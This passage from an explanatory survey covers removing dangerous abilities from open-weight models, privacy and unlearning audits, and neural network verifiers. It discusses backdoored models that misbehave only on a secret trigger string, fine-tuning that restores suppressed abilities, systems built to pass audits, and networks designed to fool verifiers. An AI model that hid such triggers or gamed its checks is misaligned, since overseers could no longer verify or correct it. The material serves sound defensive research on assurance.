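Maier says Moonshot aimed to ensure that a freely available model doesn't extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. Moonshot did not claim to have made the model harmless, but said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Constantin adds that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. By that measure, K3.1 Pro gave attackers little that they couldn't already get. This is a reasonable argument for one release, but if every developer follows it, the hacking ability available to attackers can keep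 rising even though no developer has exceeded the existing level.

### Matching the protection to the attacker's access

How much removal matters depends on what else stands in the attacker's way.

| Attacker | What they can do | What the developer can do | What removal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Write prompts and supply documents | Check prompts and answers, and close accounts | A second barrier when the checks fail |
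| Customer who can fine-tune a hosted model | Also train it on their own data | Inspect the data, limit the training, and keep checking answers | Resistance up to the training limit |
| Anyone with the weights | Train and alter the model freely | Nothing after release | Often the only barrier |

A developer can rely mainly on suppression against ordinary users. Bogen and colleagues distinguish suppression from removal. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the model but makes certain outputs less likely, or blocks them with a filter. Shankar and colleagues consider this sufficient against casual misuse but not against someone who systematically searches for prompts that get through. Removal can also help with ordinary users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could offer everyone a model trained on filtered data and give only trusted users a database of the missing knowledge. This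 would take advantage of the model's ability to use documents in its prompt.

The results on unrelated data show that fine-tuning makes suppression in the model itself much less reliable. If harmless data can have this effect, inspecting the customer's data for dangerous material isn't enough. The company should therefore test the model again after each customer's training. It can also still filter the answers, because the model stays on its own servers.

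Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any filter. The developer can't recall the copies, so the safeguard has to withstand attacks invented years later. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, and further training can't undo the delay.

### A limit on the attacker's cost

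The bicycle lock in the first section withstands any tool for fifteen minutes. A similar guarantee for a model would state how much an attacker must spend to restore a dangerous ability. For a released model $M$, one could require that every attack $A$ within a budget $B$ satisfies

$$P[\text{score}(A(M)) \ge s] \le \gamma,$$

where the budget covers computation, data and attempts, $s$ is the test score at which the ability becomes dangerous, and γ is a small probability. The attacker can use any strategy, as in the definitions of cryptography, but has limited resources.

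For safety, this is a better target than indistinguishability from retraining because it concerns the ability itself and doesn't assume that a retrained model is safe. A developer could also meet it with a model that looks nothing like a retrained one. Shankar and colleagues' standard would reject such a model even if restoring the ability cost a billion dollars.

Choosing the budget is harder for a model than for a lock. Every bicycle thief needs the full fifteen minutes, but the first person to restore an ability can publish the altered model for everyone else to use for free. The budget therefore has to exceed what the richest attacker willing to share would spend, and it has to allow for cheaper chips and better methods. But there is little point in setting it far above the cost of getting the same ability from another model. Moonshot's comparison with its rivals is an informal version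 of that reasoning.

The definition also needs a test that measures the dangerous ability. A model could score below $s$ on multiple-choice questions and still help someone in a way the questions don't cover.

O'Brien and colleagues measured resistance to particular attacks and did not prove a bound of this kind. Shankar and colleagues list robustness against attempts to recover knowledge as an open problem in the field, and find that current tests can't certify that knowledge stays removed when an attacker retrains the model.

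A proof looks most feasible against the customer who fine-tunes through a company's service, because the company controls the training. Suppose it limits each step to a change of length 0.001 in the model's parameters and allows 1,000 steps. The final model must lie within distance 1 of the original. If the company could prove that no model within that distance has the dangerous ability, no choice of training data could restore it. But this proof would be a robustness certificate for parameters instead of pixels, and the methods for calculating such certificates already struggle with large image classifiers. The proof would also have to cover every document a user might put in the prompt.

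Nothing limits the steps that someone with the weights can take to change the model. A proof that covers this attacker would have to show that none of the possible changes is a shortcut to the removed ability. Cryptographers face the same difficulty with encryption, so they assume that no shortcut exists because decades of attempts to find one have failed. But researchers have already found shortcuts for language models, including training on harmless text.

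## Can attacks and audits show that a weaker guarantee is enough?

When a proof is missing or too weak to be useful, developers can audit a system by attacking it to estimate how much protection it gives. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, explain that a proof gives an upper bound on ε and an audit gives a lower bound. If the proof gives ε = 8 and the best attack demonstrates ε = 2, the true value lies between 2 and 8, and the gap may be due to a loose proof or a poor attack. If the attack demonstrates ε = 10, there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

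### From an attack to a lower bound

An auditor first makes up a record that should be easy to detect, called a canary. They train many models with the canary and many without it, then run an attack that guesses which models had it. Let TPR be the share of models with the canary for which the attack answers "present", and let FPR be the share of the other models for which it gives the same answer. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ $e^{\varepsilon}$ · FPR + δ, so

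$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Because the auditor has only estimates of these rates, *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses the lower confidence limit for TPR and the upper confidence limit for FPR.

Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it. The attack outputs "present" for 300 models with the canary and 20 without it. The raw rates give ln(0.30/0.02), or about 2.7. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate could be as low as 27.2% and the false positive rate as high as 3.1%, so the audit shows only that ε is at least 2.2. This refutes a claim of ε = 1 but is consistent with ε = 3 or ε = 8.

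The number of training runs also limits what an audit can show. If the attack had been right about all 2,000 models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.37%, and the lower bound on ε would be 5.6, even for a program that published its entire training set. Rare disasters are even harder to measure, because a mechanism that exposes the canary once in a million runs has only a 0.1% chance of doing so during the 1,000 runs that include it.

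### Auditing with one training run

Training a large model 2,000 times is too expensive, so Steinke and colleagues plant many canaries in a single run. They flip a coin to decide whether to include each canary, train the model once, and guess which ones were included. They can decline to guess when the evidence is unclear. If the training satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, the probability of getting at least any given number of guesses right is no higher than if each guess were independently right with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, as in randomized response.

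For example, if 400 of 500 guesses are correct, the true success rate is at least about 77% with 95% confidence. That gives ε ≥ ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2. With this method, Steinke and colleagues showed that ε was at least 1.8 for an image classifier with a proved ε of 4.

Their bound is loose for DP-SGD because it allows for the worst possible mechanism. It also reduces each canary's score to a yes or a no, which discards information about the strength of the evidence. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the scores themselves. A canary's score adds up evidence from thousands of noisy training steps, so it closely follows a bell curve. They fit one curve to the scores of included canaries and another to those of excluded canaries, then calculate the smallest ε consistent with the data.

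Agrawal and colleagues compared this method with the 2023 method and one that Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues published in 2025. They also planted three errors, modelled on real mistakes, in the training code to see which audits would detect them. The developer claims ε = 8 in every row.

| Training code | True ε | 2023 audit | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
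| Too little noise for the clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Each record used twice as often as planned | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

Only the 2026 audit puts ε above 8 for all three errors. The 2023 audit would have missed all three, even though one of them nearly tripled ε.

The result of 6.65 for the correct code also supports Cebere and colleagues' point that the standard proof has little slack against an attacker who sees every training step. A developer who thinks ε = 8 is safe in practice has to argue that real attackers will have less access.

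### A low score can come from a poor canary

Audits usually find less leakage when the attacker sees only the finished model. At a proved ε of 4, *UniAud* (2025) cites lower bounds of about 1.3 for these attackers and about 2.2 for attackers who can watch training. Some of the gap between the measured bounds and the proved ε comes from the canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that better canaries can raise the measured lower bound several times over with the same auditing procedure.

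Canaries are especially hard to design for language models. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, audited Google's Gemma 3 models after fine-tuning them on emails from the energy company Enron. To create canaries, they had Gemma write plausible company emails at a setting that made its word choice unusually random. These emails were odd enough to stand out but normal enough for the model to learn. Completely random words stand out even more, but they often made weaker canaries because the fine-tuning adjusted too little of the model to memorise them.

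Mitchell and colleagues also trained a smaller Gemma model using DP-SGD with very little noise. The proven μ was about 13,000, or about 570 under a more realistic assumption about how often training used each record. Both values are too large to be useful guarantees, since an attacker can be right over 99% of the time even at μ = 6. Yet audits with every older type of canary stayed below the team's threshold for concern, which was detecting 75% of canaries with a 25% false-positive rate. Only the new canaries exceeded it. A year earlier, an auditor without the new canaries could have concluded that this amount of noise was enough.

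Publishing a model's text while keeping the model private reduces the leakage but doesn't remove it. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 emails from each fine-tuned model, trained another model on them, and attacked this second model. They could still detect many of the original canaries and even reconstruct some of their text.

Audits also become less informative once developers design systems to pass them. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) added a filter to DP-SGD that removes the most unusual examples during training. They proved that the filter leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged. On two standard image datasets, the audited ε fell to about zero at almost every setting, including a guaranteed ε of 10, usually with little loss of accuracy.

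Modi and colleagues say that either the filtered training is more private than the proof shows or the audits miss some of the leakage. The second is a serious possibility, because canaries are unusual by design and the filter is good at removing them. If the filter removes the canaries, the audit can't measure how much the model leaks about the records it was trained on. But when Modi and colleagues tested canaries designed to evade the filter, the filter still reduced the measured leakage. They call the audited ε a "moving target" that future attacks may raise.

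### When the code and the proof describe different training

The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the code includes each record in each batch independently at random. Such sampling is slow for large datasets, so many developers shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size. With 100 batches in each pass through the data, random sampling has a 37% chance of never using a particular record in a pass, while shuffling always uses it exactly once. The standard analysis relies on that extra uncertainty, so it doesn't apply to shuffled batches.

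Developers commonly shuffled their data but reported the ε for random sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the two methods can give substantially different values of ε in a simplified version of DP-SGD. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, then audited 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private training. One paper disclosed the shuffling, and Annamalai and colleagues found it in the other's code. About two-thirds of the combinations leaked substantially more than the reported ε allows. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

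| Dataset | Claimed ε | Measured ε (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365, photographs of places | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat, conversations | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 3.00 | 12.73 |

These audits applied the papers' settings to a simplified mechanism, not to the models themselves. The attacker could choose every record's gradient, which would ruin a real model. Annamalai and colleagues therefore also trained real classifiers on clothing photographs and let the attacker choose only the target's gradient and one other gradient per batch. With batches of 100, they measured an ε of at least 3.46, compared with the claimed 1.0.

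When the attacker could choose only the target's gradient, the measured ε was below the claimed value in every setting. An audit that used only that attacker would have missed the error. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, 1,000 trained models were too few to show that the claimed (ε, δ) guarantee was false, but 10,000 were enough.

None of this shows that a realistic attacker can extract anyone's data from the published models. But the reported values were not valid guarantees, and a developer who wants a guarantee has to change the code or find a proof that fits it. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) provides a practical way to sample batches at random on large datasets. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives a tight analysis of another method, which puts each record into a randomly chosen batch. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable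 Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* focuses on shuffling because it remains common in practice.

### Averages hide the people most at risk

Many privacy defences have no proof, and their developers rely on showing that attacks fail. Suppose an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 people with certainty and has to guess about the other 990. It will be right about 50.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though those ten people have no privacy.

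Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found that earlier evaluations had overlooked the most vulnerable records and used weak attacks. They retested five defences and measured about ten times as much leakage as the earlier evaluations had. None of the five was competitive with well-tuned DP-SGD, even when DP-SGD's proven ε was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

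A test can miss a leak, as the defence HAMP shows. Membership inference often relies on a model being unusually confident about its training examples. Modi and colleagues explain that HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with scores from random images, keeping only the ranking of the possible answers. This defeats attacks that use the scores, but an attack that uses only the model's chosen labels still works because the model still treats its training examples differently from other examples.

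Aerni and colleagues' result gives some support to relaxed guarantees. DP-SGD with a very large ε can protect people better than a defence designed around particular attacks. But the evidence for that protection comes from testing, so its reliability depends on the strength of the attacks used.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning without a proof has the same problem. A common test trains one attack for all deleted records and reports its average success. In 2024, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tailored an attack to each record and found that existing unlearning methods leaked more than earlier tests had suggested. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Naderloui, Yan and colleagues argue that even this attack underestimates the leakage because it targets randomly chosen records, most of which are fairly safe.

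Naderloui and colleagues targeted vulnerable records instead. Their attacker could query only the unlearned model but could train other models for comparison. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the attack detected at least 20% of the targeted images at a 1% false-positive rate. For short passages of text, it detected up to 54%.

A test can also be too strict. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small language models, repeating the training with different random seeds to get 45 cases. They then tried to remove some of the facts and keep the rest. For each case, they trained a reference model that had never seen the facts to be removed, which is what perfect unlearning should produce.

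Their certification test had three parts:

- The model must not find new wordings of the removed facts more familiar than facts it never learned.
- Its prediction error on the facts it should keep must be at most 0.5.
- If someone teaches it the removed facts again, its behaviour must return to within 0.5 of the original model's on other text.

Out of 45 cases, the reference model passed the first part in 43, the second in 11, the third in 7, and all three in one.

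This result shows that the thresholds were wrong. Even the original model, which had learned all the facts, met the limit for retained facts in only 4 cases, with a typical error of 1.2. It also failed the third part in 31 cases, because the extra training changed its behaviour by more than the test allowed. A developer whose unlearned model failed this test would learn almost nothing about whether the unlearning had worked.

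Yang and Yeung then set new thresholds based on the reference model's own scores and on how much those scores vary between retraining runs. With these thresholds, at least one unlearned model passed in 15 of the 45 cases. But most of the passing models came from the Qwen family, where scores varied most between retraining runs and the test was therefore most lenient.

Another experiment used a model that kept all its knowledge but gave the forbidden answers a fixed penalty. In 12 of the 45 cases, the model passed every test that relied only on its responses. Teaching it the facts again would have exposed it, because suppressed knowledge returns almost at once.

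A dishonest company could exploit these weaknesses. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can pass one unlearning test and fail another, so a company can publish only the favourable results. It can also make the model pass a test while the data still influences it. An outside auditor should therefore choose the tests and first run them on a retrained reference model.

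### What a failed attack can justify

A successful attack can refute a guarantee, but a failed attack can only support accepting a weaker guarantee. How much support it gives depends on whether the auditor's attacker was at least as capable as the real one.

A hospital might keep a model on its own servers, with a proved ε of 8. The hospital controls what outsiders can see, so it can test the model against attackers with that access, give them extra knowledge, and have them target its most unusual patients. If strong attacks fail, the hospital has a reasonable case for accepting ε = 8, and the proof still limits the damage from attacks nobody has tried. The hospital can repeat the audit when better attacks appear and withdraw the model if one succeeds.

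The case is much weaker if the hospital publishes the model's weights, because it can't recall the copies when a better attack appears. The new canaries for Gemma illustrate this risk, since they revealed leakage that older canaries had missed in the same model.

Failed attacks are even weaker evidence about behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. If 3,000 randomly chosen tests produce no failures, the failure rate on similar inputs is probably below 0.1%. That may be enough when nobody chooses the inputs to cause a failure. But a developer could train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret string of 20 letters. A million random strings would have less than one chance in 10²² of including it. Some backdoors may be impossible for any practical test to detect.

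## What does a proof about a neural network leave unproved?

A proof could rule out a backdoor that random tests would miss. Programs called neural network verifiers search for such proofs automatically. But their proofs are usually about a mathematical description of the network, not the running program that people rely on.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", and usually supports "unsafe" with a counterexample, an allowed input that breaks the property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "safe", and complete if it returns "safe" whenever the property holds.

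Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "safe" is complete. Szász and colleagues point out that ordinary attack testing is also complete if the tester declares a network safe whenever the attacks fail. Such testing never rejects a safe network, but it can pass an unsafe one.

Soundness matters more for safety. An incomplete verifier leaves some questions open, while an unsound one can put a dangerous network into use.

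### Bounding a network with two units

Suppose a tiny network sets a car's brake pressure $y$ from one sensor reading $x$ between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x + 0.5), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x - 0.5), \quad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

The brakes lock if $y$ exceeds 1.1. That can't happen, because $y$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from −0.5 to 0.5, then stays at 1. A verifier has to establish this by calculation, and it usually starts with the method that takes the least compute.

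1. Interval bound propagation. Over all readings, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1.5, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The pressure is therefore at most 1.5, which is too loose to prove the property.
2. Convex relaxation. The verifier replaces each bent function with straight lines above and below it. Here $h_1$ is at most $0.75(x+1)$, the line joining its values at the two ends, while $h_2$ is at least 0 and at least $x - 0.5$. Both bounds depend on the same $x$, so the verifier can subtract one from the other. The result is largest at $x = 0.5$, where it is 1.125. This is much closer but still too high.
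3. Splitting. The verifier considers readings below and above 0.5 separately. Below 0.5, $h_2$ is zero and $h_1$ is at most 1. Above 0.5, both units are on, so $y = (x+0.5) - (x-0.5) = 1$. The pressure never exceeds 1 in either case, which proves the property.

A verifier that stops after the second step returns "unknown" for a safe controller, which is a false alarm if an engineer treats "unknown" as a failure. Splitting removes false alarms, but each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Modern verifiers avoid most of them by dropping a case as soon as its bounds are good enough.

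### How far verifiers reach

A standard test for verifiers uses 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) gave each tool 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved all 186 problems, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

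The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The table shows some of the winner's results.

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
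| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about a network. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves few units whose state is uncertain. The transformers, simplified versions of the type of network behind language models, are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but use operations that are harder to bound. The language model Kimi K3 is about 20,000 times larger than VGG16.

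The competition's language problems show how a proof can cover only a small part of a system. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses them to recognise, for example, people asking whether they are talking to a robot. The tools had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every input in a box around many rewordings of the same sentence, or find a counterexample. The winner solved all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the proofs don't cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

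### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is also a program and can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, produced at least one wrong result or invalid counterexample. The competition detects a false "safe" result mainly when another tool finds a counterexample, so some errors probably go unnoticed.

On the 200 transformer problems, for example, a tool called ACT returned "safe" every time, while the winner did so for 123. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers of this benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples, so it may not expose unsound tools. ACT may be better at these problems, but a program that returned "safe" without calculating anything would have received the same perfect score.

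To catch such errors, researchers have built test problems with known answers, and others with counterexamples that the usual searches are unlikely to find. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output its proof. A much simpler program could then check the proof, and users would have to trust only the checker. This would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code an AI system wrote.

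### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In exact arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} = 1$. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, the computer rounds $2^{24}+1$ to $2^{24}$, so the answer is 0. If it subtracts first, then adds 1, the answer is 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

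This became a practical problem at the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. In 2026, the organisers standardised the software used to check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes the results reproducible but doesn't settle whether a borderline counterexample is valid on other systems.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit differences between the arithmetic assumed in a proof and the floating-point arithmetic a computer performs. They used MIPVerify, a verifier designed to be complete, on small classifiers of handwritten digits and colour photographs.

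1. They took an image for which MIPVerify had proved the classifier robust, and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brought the classifier closest to a different answer.
3. They repeatedly added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying within the allowed range, until rounding errors changed the answer.

They tried the attack on 64 images with each of five standard ways of calculating convolutions, the main operation in these networks. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including 32 of the 64 that used Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors.

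The attack requires images on the very edge of what MIPVerify can prove. An attacker who can submit any image can create them. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also found adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images, so the problem is not limited to specially constructed images.

Incomplete verifiers can be safer against rounding errors. CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds without splitting, proved robustness for 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were loose enough to leave a margin for those errors.

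### Networks designed to fool a verifier

That margin disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built one with a unit that is always off in exact arithmetic but that rounding errors can turn on. Later layers can multiply the tiny result by ten million, enough to change the output decisively. CROWN certified this network, and Jia and Rinard then found adversarial inputs for all five ways of calculating its output.

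Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact formula, from practical soundness, which concerns the program people run. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. They also built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their answers when they detect a particular order or precision of calculation. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

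In a simplified version, a network calculates $z = 2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ and adds $10(1-z)$ to the score for "toaster". In exact arithmetic, $z$ is 1 and the score doesn't change. If the user runs the network in single precision, $z$ is 0 and the score rises by 10 for every image. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would correctly prove that the formula is safe, but the running network would still label every cat as a toaster. More precise verification doesn't solve the problem unless the user runs the network with the same precision.

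How serious rounding errors are depends on who made the network. A developer who trained it can reasonably ask for a proof with a margin well above the rounding errors measured on the computers in use. Jia and Rinard reject this approach because a margin alone proves nothing and some networks amplify rounding errors enormously. Their objection is decisive for a network downloaded from a stranger, who may have designed it to amplify them.

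Two other repairs are more rigorous. The verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that they include all rounding errors. But those bounds are valid only for particular ways of doing the calculation, and a faster chip or a new software library may invalidate them. Alternatively, the developer can restrict the network to evenly spaced values. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error is below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. Jia and Rinard note that researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks.

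### The same problem in privacy software

Rounding errors have also broken differential privacy. The proofs assume noise drawn from a continuous distribution, but a computer can produce only certain values, with uneven gaps between them. Suppose the true count is 11 with Alice's record and 10 without it. If the program could have produced some noisy result from 11 but not from 10, anyone who sees that result knows that Alice is in the data. The ratio between the result's probabilities with and without her record is then infinite, so no finite ε applies, however much noise the program adds.

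de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2025), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, fixed this with SampCert, a library of noise generators. It uses versions of the Laplace and Gaussian distributions that produce only whole numbers, and it calculates with exact fractions. More than 12,000 lines of proof, which the Lean proof assistant checks, establish that the algorithms produce the right distributions and that these provide the promised privacy. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert in its differential privacy products. The code is faster than an earlier program for the same discrete Gaussian noise, partly because its developers could optimise it aggressively without fear of introducing a privacy flaw.

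SampCert works well because a noise generator is small and its designers could choose an algorithm that avoids rounding. Its specification is also exact, since mathematicians can write down the distribution the program should produce. Users still have to trust the source of random bits and the tool that converts the Lean code into a program they can run. They must also add the right amount of noise for the unit they want to protect.

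### Two precedents from ordinary software

Verified software has failed in places its proofs did not cover. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that spread a service across several computers and had machine-checked proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the routines that send messages over the network, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

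Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to test these boundaries, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A developer who has verified an image classifier should likewise test the code that resizes each photograph before the classifier receives it.

The other failure, also from 2017, affected WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a secret key. Researchers had proved years earlier that this exchange keeps the key secret, but Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to attack WPA2 without learning the key.

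The attacker blocks the device's last message, so the router sends its previous one again. The device then installs the same key again and resets its packet counter. WPA2 hides each packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits that depends on the key and the counter, so after the reset the device reuses the same streams. An attacker who knows the content of one packet can work out its stream and decrypt another packet that uses the same stream.

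The proof was correct and the key stayed secret, but the proof didn't cover when a device should install the key. Manufacturers could fix the flaw with a software update that stops devices from reinstalling a key already in use.

### Which relaxations lose answers, and which lose soundness?

| Relaxation | What a "safe" result establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loose bounds or a time limit | Every allowed input is safe | Some safe networks remain unproved |
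| Statistical verification | With high confidence, few inputs are unsafe | An attacker may find the exceptions |
| Searching for counterexamples | The search found none | Counterexamples may be hard to find |
| Ignoring rounding errors | The exact formula is safe | The running program may differ |

Only the first preserves soundness, but it can still leave many questions unanswered. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool without splitting, produced 544 proofs in the main track of the 2026 competition, compared with the winner's 1,982. The gap varies by task, and on the malware-detection problems SuperSimple proved 120 properties and the winner 121.

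Undecided cases can also mislead people who compare networks. Ladner and colleagues report results for two classifiers of small photographs, one a wider version of the other. With 1,000 seconds per image, the best verifier could certify correct answers for 66% of images with the ordinary network and 60% with the wider one. It ran out of time on 7% of images with the ordinary network and 14% with the wider one. If the networks are robust on all the undecided images, the true figures are about 73% and 75%, and the wider network is more robust. A developer who picks the ordinary network for its higher certified score may therefore be picking the network that is easier to verify rather than the more robust one.

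An incomplete verifier is acceptable whenever people have a safe way to handle "unknown". An engineer can retrain the network, give the verifier more time or use a simpler controller for the readings that remain unproved. After enough false alarms, however, people may start treating "unknown" as "probably fine" and so lose soundness without deciding to.

Statistical verification checks randomly drawn inputs. If a share $p$ of the allowed inputs were unsafe, the chance that $n$ independent draws would all miss them is

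$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

About 6.9 million draws without a failure therefore show, with 99.9% confidence, that fewer than one input in a million is unsafe. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the method can handle networks far too large for a proof. NNV and n2v, two tools in the 2026 competition, offer a related method that predicts a likely range for the outputs.

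Sampling tools without such a guarantee are riskier. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones, and returns "safe" if none breaks the property. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, under the stricter of two scoring rules, SobolBox produced 55 of the 62 incorrect results in the main track.

The competition's scoring encourages some guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool gains on average by returning "safe" whenever the chance of being caught in an error is below 1 in 16. Guessing at those odds would be reckless when verifying an aircraft controller, though it is tolerable in a contest.

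Like probabilistic robustness, statistical verification is a good choice when nobody selects inputs to cause a failure and occasional errors are tolerable. One of the competition's networks predicts when an aircraft part will wear out, and the noise in its sensor readings is random, not chosen to fool it. Mechanics still need another way to catch the rare bad prediction. A malware detector needs a sound proof, because the people who write malware can keep altering a file until they find a version the detector misses.

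## Can an AI system be proved safe in the world it acts in?

A verifier can prove that a controller never sets a car's brake pressure too high. Whether the car stops in time also depends on the road, the tyres and the pedestrian in front of it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs that cover such outcomes too. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

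- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

Advocates of formal guarantees argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for powerful AI systems, and they cite civil engineering as an example. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

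### A scale from no assurance to proof

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier does | What people know when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative assurance | Nothing |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which are improvised at level 1, standardised at level 2 and partly randomised at level 3 | The tests found no failure |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for failures, at level 5 by also looking inside the system | The search found no failure |
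| 6–7 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever | The search has found no failure yet |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered | How much remains unchecked |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | The limit, if the world model is right |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to check | The limit, if the world model is right |

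They say that strong guarantees require at least level 8. Levels 6 and 7 offer only an asymptotic guarantee, which describes what happens as the running time goes to infinity, so someone who stops the search after a week can conclude little more than at level 5.

World models and specifications also have their own scales. World models range from a learned simulator that nobody can inspect to models that experts have audited or derived from the laws of physics. The top level needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete account of everything people want. A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another, because even a level-10 proof applies only to the simulator if it is based on a learned one.

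### A guarantee for a water tank

Suppose a controller has to keep a tank from overflowing at 100 cm. In the world model, water flows in at up to 3 cm per minute, a pump removes 5 cm per minute, and the sensor is accurate to within 2 cm. Once a minute, the controller reads the sensor and runs the pump for the next minute if the reading is 90 cm or more.

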